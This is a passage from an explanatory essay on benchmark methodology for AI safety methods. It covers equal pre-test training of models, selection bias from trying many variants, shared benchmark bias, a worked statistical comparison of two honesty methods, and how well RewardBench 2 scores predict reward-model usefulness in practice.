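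The extra training did not erase all real differences between models, since models trained with more computation still scored higher afterwards. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also checked that the procedure could remove an advantage they had created themselves. They gave a copy of each of the larger old models extra practice, which produced a lead much like that of the newer models. When they trained both the originals and the copies further, the lead disappeared.

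Another experiment suggests that the newer models' lead on MMLU came from skill with its format rather than from memorised questions. Researchers usually score ARC and HellaSwag by calculating the probability of each answer separately, and the newer models had no clear lead on these tests. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options together, as MMLU does, the newer models led by roughly as much as they had on MMLU. When they scored MMLU's answers separately, the lead on MMLU disappeared. The questions were the same in both formats, so leaked questions would not easily explain the change.

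Preparing the models equally also changed their rankings. The 56 models moved by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, and one moved 21 places on GSM8K.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, asked whether equal preparation also makes different benchmarks agree. They used 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks that supply training data. Their procedure for each model and benchmark was:

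1. Train the model on the benchmark's own training questions for five passes, at three different learning rates.
2. Pick the best resulting version using separate validation questions.
3. Score that version on the test questions.
4. Rank all 61 models, and compare the ranking with those from the other 23 benchmarks.

Kendall's tau measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 without the training to 0.76 with it. If we ignore ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76% of model pairs before and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

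This is good evidence that uneven preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks, but it may overstate how much equal tuning can help in comparing rival safety methods. The 61 models varied enormously in size, and after equal preparation a single factor that rises with training computation accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. When two safety methods are applied to the same model, there is no difference in size to make the benchmarks agree. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks on which training behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, and this could make average agreement look better.

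Equal preparation also depends on the practice material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on 500 problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They propose an alternative that needs only one solved example. The model practises on the test questions without the answers and is rewarded for matching its own most common answer. When they left half the questions out of this practice, scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

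Fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model led the original by an average of 27 points before this preparation and by almost nothing afterwards. The 27-point figure comes from earlier papers, so different test conditions could explain some of the change. One version, trained on a stronger model's answers, kept a consistent lead, which suggests that real improvements can remain after equal preparation.

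### Fair rankings and accurate scores

Tuning two safety methods equally would mean using the same base model, tuning data, number of variants and rule for choosing a winner. *OpenUnlearning* partly did this by giving each method 27 trials. But with the same number of trials, chance raises the best score more for a method whose settings differ widely. With a standard error of 1.3 points, the best of 27 useless variants gains about 0.8 points on average if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, and about 2.2 points if the correlation is 0.3. Researchers also have to be careful with extra training, because it can undo some methods. For example, an unlearned model can quickly recover what it had lost.

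Equal tuning can make a ranking fair without making the scores accurate. Suppose researchers tune two honesty methods on TruthfulQA to the same extent, and the methods gain 15 and 12 points. If 8 points of each gain come from making the model deny more of the claims it is asked about, which tends to raise TruthfulQA scores, the real gains are 7 and 4 points. The ranking and the 3-point lead are still correct, but each score overstates the improvement by 8 points.

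Even the ranking can be wrong, because two methods with equal access to a shortcut may not use it equally. If denial accounts for 10 points of one method's 15-point gain and 5 points of the other's 12-point gain, the real gains are 5 and 7, and the second method is better. Equal tuning can't correct this, and only questions that don't reward the shortcut would reveal it.

Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish a model's potential, which is what it can achieve after preparation, from its performance as released. A developer who plans to train a model further should care about its potential. Someone who will use a model or safety method unchanged still needs a direct test of it.

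### Why agreement on one benchmark is weak support

Suppose ten groups each develop a different honesty method, and all ten report gains on TruthfulQA. If TruthfulQA exaggerates the benefit of this whole type of method, all ten results contain the same error, so they are not ten independent confirmations that such methods make models more honest.

A benchmark's bias is the difference between the average gain it would show with unlimited questions of its kind and the average gain in real use. Suppose this bias has a standard deviation of 3 points, and each method's own noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The typical error in the average of m methods is then √(3² + 1.5² / m), and adding methods reduces only the second term. If each method used a different benchmark, with independent biases, the error would be √((3² + 1.5²) / m).

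| Number of methods | Typical error, all on one benchmark | Typical error, each on its own benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 points | 3.4 points |
| 2 | 3.2 points | 2.4 points |
| 5 | 3.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 3.0 points | 1.1 points |

Results from two methods on two benchmarks are better evidence about the general approach than results from ten methods on one. This is true only if the benchmarks are independent, and many are not. StrongREJECT and AdvBench, for example, overlap. Groups that use the same automatic judge or write questions from the same template can also share errors.

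Published margins of error usually leave out this kind of bias. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) shows the effect for speech recognition, with 21 models tested on 50 languages. When the paper repeatedly resampled speakers but kept the languages fixed, 201 of the 210 pairs of models kept their order in at least 97.5% of the draws. Only 183 pairs did when it resampled languages too. The less certain pairs were at most four places apart, so the broad ranking held, but many close comparisons depended on which languages the test contained. Resampling languages also can't reveal a fault that all 50 share, such as a flaw in how the recordings were made.

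A bias that affects two methods equally cancels out when you compare them. Agreement on one benchmark is therefore better evidence that one version of a general approach beats another than that the approach works.

### A worked comparison of two methods

Suppose gains on a test have a standard error of 1.3 points. Method A gains 5.0 points and method B gains 3.5. A is the best of 200 variants, while B's developers chose one version in advance and ran it once.

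B's gain is 2.7 standard errors, and a useless method would gain that much or more with a probability of about 0.004. A's gain is 3.8 standard errors. A single useless variant would gain that much or more with a probability of about 0.00006, but A's developers tried 200 variants. If the variants' errors are independent and the developers chose all 200 before seeing any scores, the probability that at least one useless variant gains 5.0 points or more is 1 − (1 − 0.00006)^200, or about 0.012. The evidence that B has any effect is therefore slightly stronger than the evidence for A, even though A's gain is larger.

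| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported gain | 5.0 points | 3.5 points |
| Variants tried | 200 | 1 |
| Average gain from luck if every variant is useless | 3.6 points | 0 |
| Chance of so large a gain from useless methods | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| The same chance if A's variants have an error correlation of 0.7 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| The same chance with independent errors and a benchmark bias of 3 points | 0.32 | 0.14 |

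A's figure depends on how its developers searched. If the variants' errors had a correlation of about 0.7, the two methods would have equally strong evidence. If the developers designed each variant after seeing earlier scores, the chance could be higher than 0.012. B's figure assumes that its developers would have published the result whatever it was. If ten groups had each run one useless method and only the best result had appeared, the chance of a 3.5-point gain would be about 0.035.

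These probabilities don't show which method is better, so a reader also has to estimate how much of A's 5.0-point gain is real. If all 200 variants were equally good, luck would add about 3.6 points to the best score, leaving a real gain of about 1.4. If the variants differed in quality, more of the gain could be real, and the full set of scores would help the reader estimate how much. Suppose the 200 scores average zero with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and their errors are independent. Their variance is 3.24, and noise with a standard deviation of 1.3 points accounts for 1.69 of it. The other 48% comes from real differences between variants, so A's expected real gain is about 0.48 × 5.0, or 2.4 points.

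B's estimate stays at 3.5 points, though a reader who thinks most new methods do little should lower it somewhat. The 1.1-point gap is smaller than B's standard error alone, so the results don't show which method is better.

Neither probability accounts for leakage. If B's training data contained close copies of the test questions, B could gain 3.5 points on its first run without being useful elsewhere, and its probability of 0.004 would be irrelevant.

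The same is true of benchmark bias. Both probabilities assume that a method with no real benefit gains nothing on average, but it might gain several points on a biased test. If this bias has a standard deviation of 3 points, as in the example of the ten groups, B's total standard error is √(1.3² + 3²), or 3.3 points. B's gain is then about one standard error, and the chance that a method with no real benefit would gain that much rises from 0.004 to 0.14. For A, the chance rises to about 0.32.

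A reader or an independent evaluator could compare A and B in these steps:

1. State the claim to be tested. "A works", "A is better than B" and "A is better for our users" need different evidence.
2. Measure both gains from the same baseline, with the same base model, questions and judge. Two papers on honesty methods gave baselines 3.6 points apart for the same model.
3. Get the scores of all variants, and correct each winner's score for luck.
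4. Look for leaked items and shortcuts, and check that each method beats simple changes to the model's settings, as Sun did.
5. Tune both methods again on the same data with the same number of tries, and repeat each search to see how much the winner varies.
6. Fix both methods, and score each once on fresh questions of the same kind.
7. Test both on different kinds of questions and, if possible, in actual use.

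An evaluator who doesn't have the resources to tune the methods again can skip the fifth step, but the result will then apply only to the two finished versions, not to the approaches behind them. The sixth step removes the effect of luck in selection, and philosophers who disagree about double counting can all accept its result as evidence. Keeping the new questions secret until the test also prevents direct leakage. If one method is right and the other wrong on 10% of the questions, a test of about 2,000 questions would measure the difference in their accuracy with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

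The seventh step can reverse the result of the sixth. If A does better on new questions like those in the benchmark but B does better in actual use, a company should choose B, and researchers should treat A's lead as specific to the benchmark.

### RewardBench 2 and actual use

Researchers seldom check whether a benchmark predicts results in practice, but they have for reward models, which give each answer a number meant to reflect its quality. Developers use reward models to pick the best of several answers, or to train a language model to write answers that score higher. RewardBench, the most widely used test of reward models, took its prompts from existing benchmarks. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a replacement, RewardBench 2, and compared reward models' scores on it with their results in both uses.

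The new test has 1,865 prompts covering six areas, including safety, factual accuracy and mathematics. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked a chatbot. Malik and colleagues compared the prompts with 20 widely used tests to make sure none overlapped. In most of the test, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, whereas the old test offered two.

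Reward models score about 20 points lower on average on the new test than on the old one. This drop doesn't measure overfitting to the old test, because the format and difficulty also changed. If a reward model scores the right answer above any single wrong one 90% of the time, and these comparisons are independent, it will score the right answer above all three wrong ones only 73% of the time. The change of format could therefore explain most of the drop.

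Scores on the old and new tests agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those Malik and colleagues trained. Malik and colleagues suggest that outside developers may have adapted to the old test. This is weak evidence of tuning, because the models Malik and colleagues trained could also have varied more in quality, which would make their scores on the two tests agree more closely even without any tuning.

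To check the first use, the researchers had a language model write 16 answers to each question in seven ordinary benchmarks. For each question, they then scored the answer that each of 113 reward models rated highest. A reward model's average result had a correlation of 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score, so RewardBench 2 is a good guide for this use.

For the second use, they trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In PPO, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. In the table, a matched reward model comes from the same model family as the language model and was trained on similar prompts.

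| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Result when picking the best of 16 answers | Result after PPO training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Matched, but deliberately trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Unmatched | 5 | 65.6–72.9 | 49.2–56.4 | 54.5–58.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, raised the language model's average by only 0.4 points, while one that scored 49.8 raised it by 6.1. Among the 14 reward models trained on normal preferences, the correlation between benchmark score and result is about 0.66 for picking answers and −0.72 for PPO training. The PPO correlation is negative mostly because the unmatched models had high benchmark scores and poor training results. Among the nine matched models, the benchmark score made almost no difference. Each PPO result is also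 the best of several settings and stages of training, so differences of a point mean little.

The benchmark still helps rule out very bad reward models for PPO training. The three trained on reversed preferences had the lowest scores on the benchmark, and two of them gave the worst training results. But developers can't use it to choose among the good ones. Malik and colleagues advise them to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model, instead of using the finished reward model.

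They found the same weak link with PPO results for the older benchmarks they checked, but a differently designed test might do better. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong correlation between PPO results and its own test, which trains a small classifier on each reward model's internal activity, using the same examples for every model, to check whether that activity reflects qualities such as harmlessness and correctness. The two studies used different reward models and training set-ups, so their results don't show whether the test's design explains the stronger correlation.

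The same question arises if developers can use A and B in more than one way. A company might use an honesty method to improve answers that go straight to users, or to produce training data for another model. Evidence that a benchmark predicts success in one use would not show that it ranks A and B correctly for the other.
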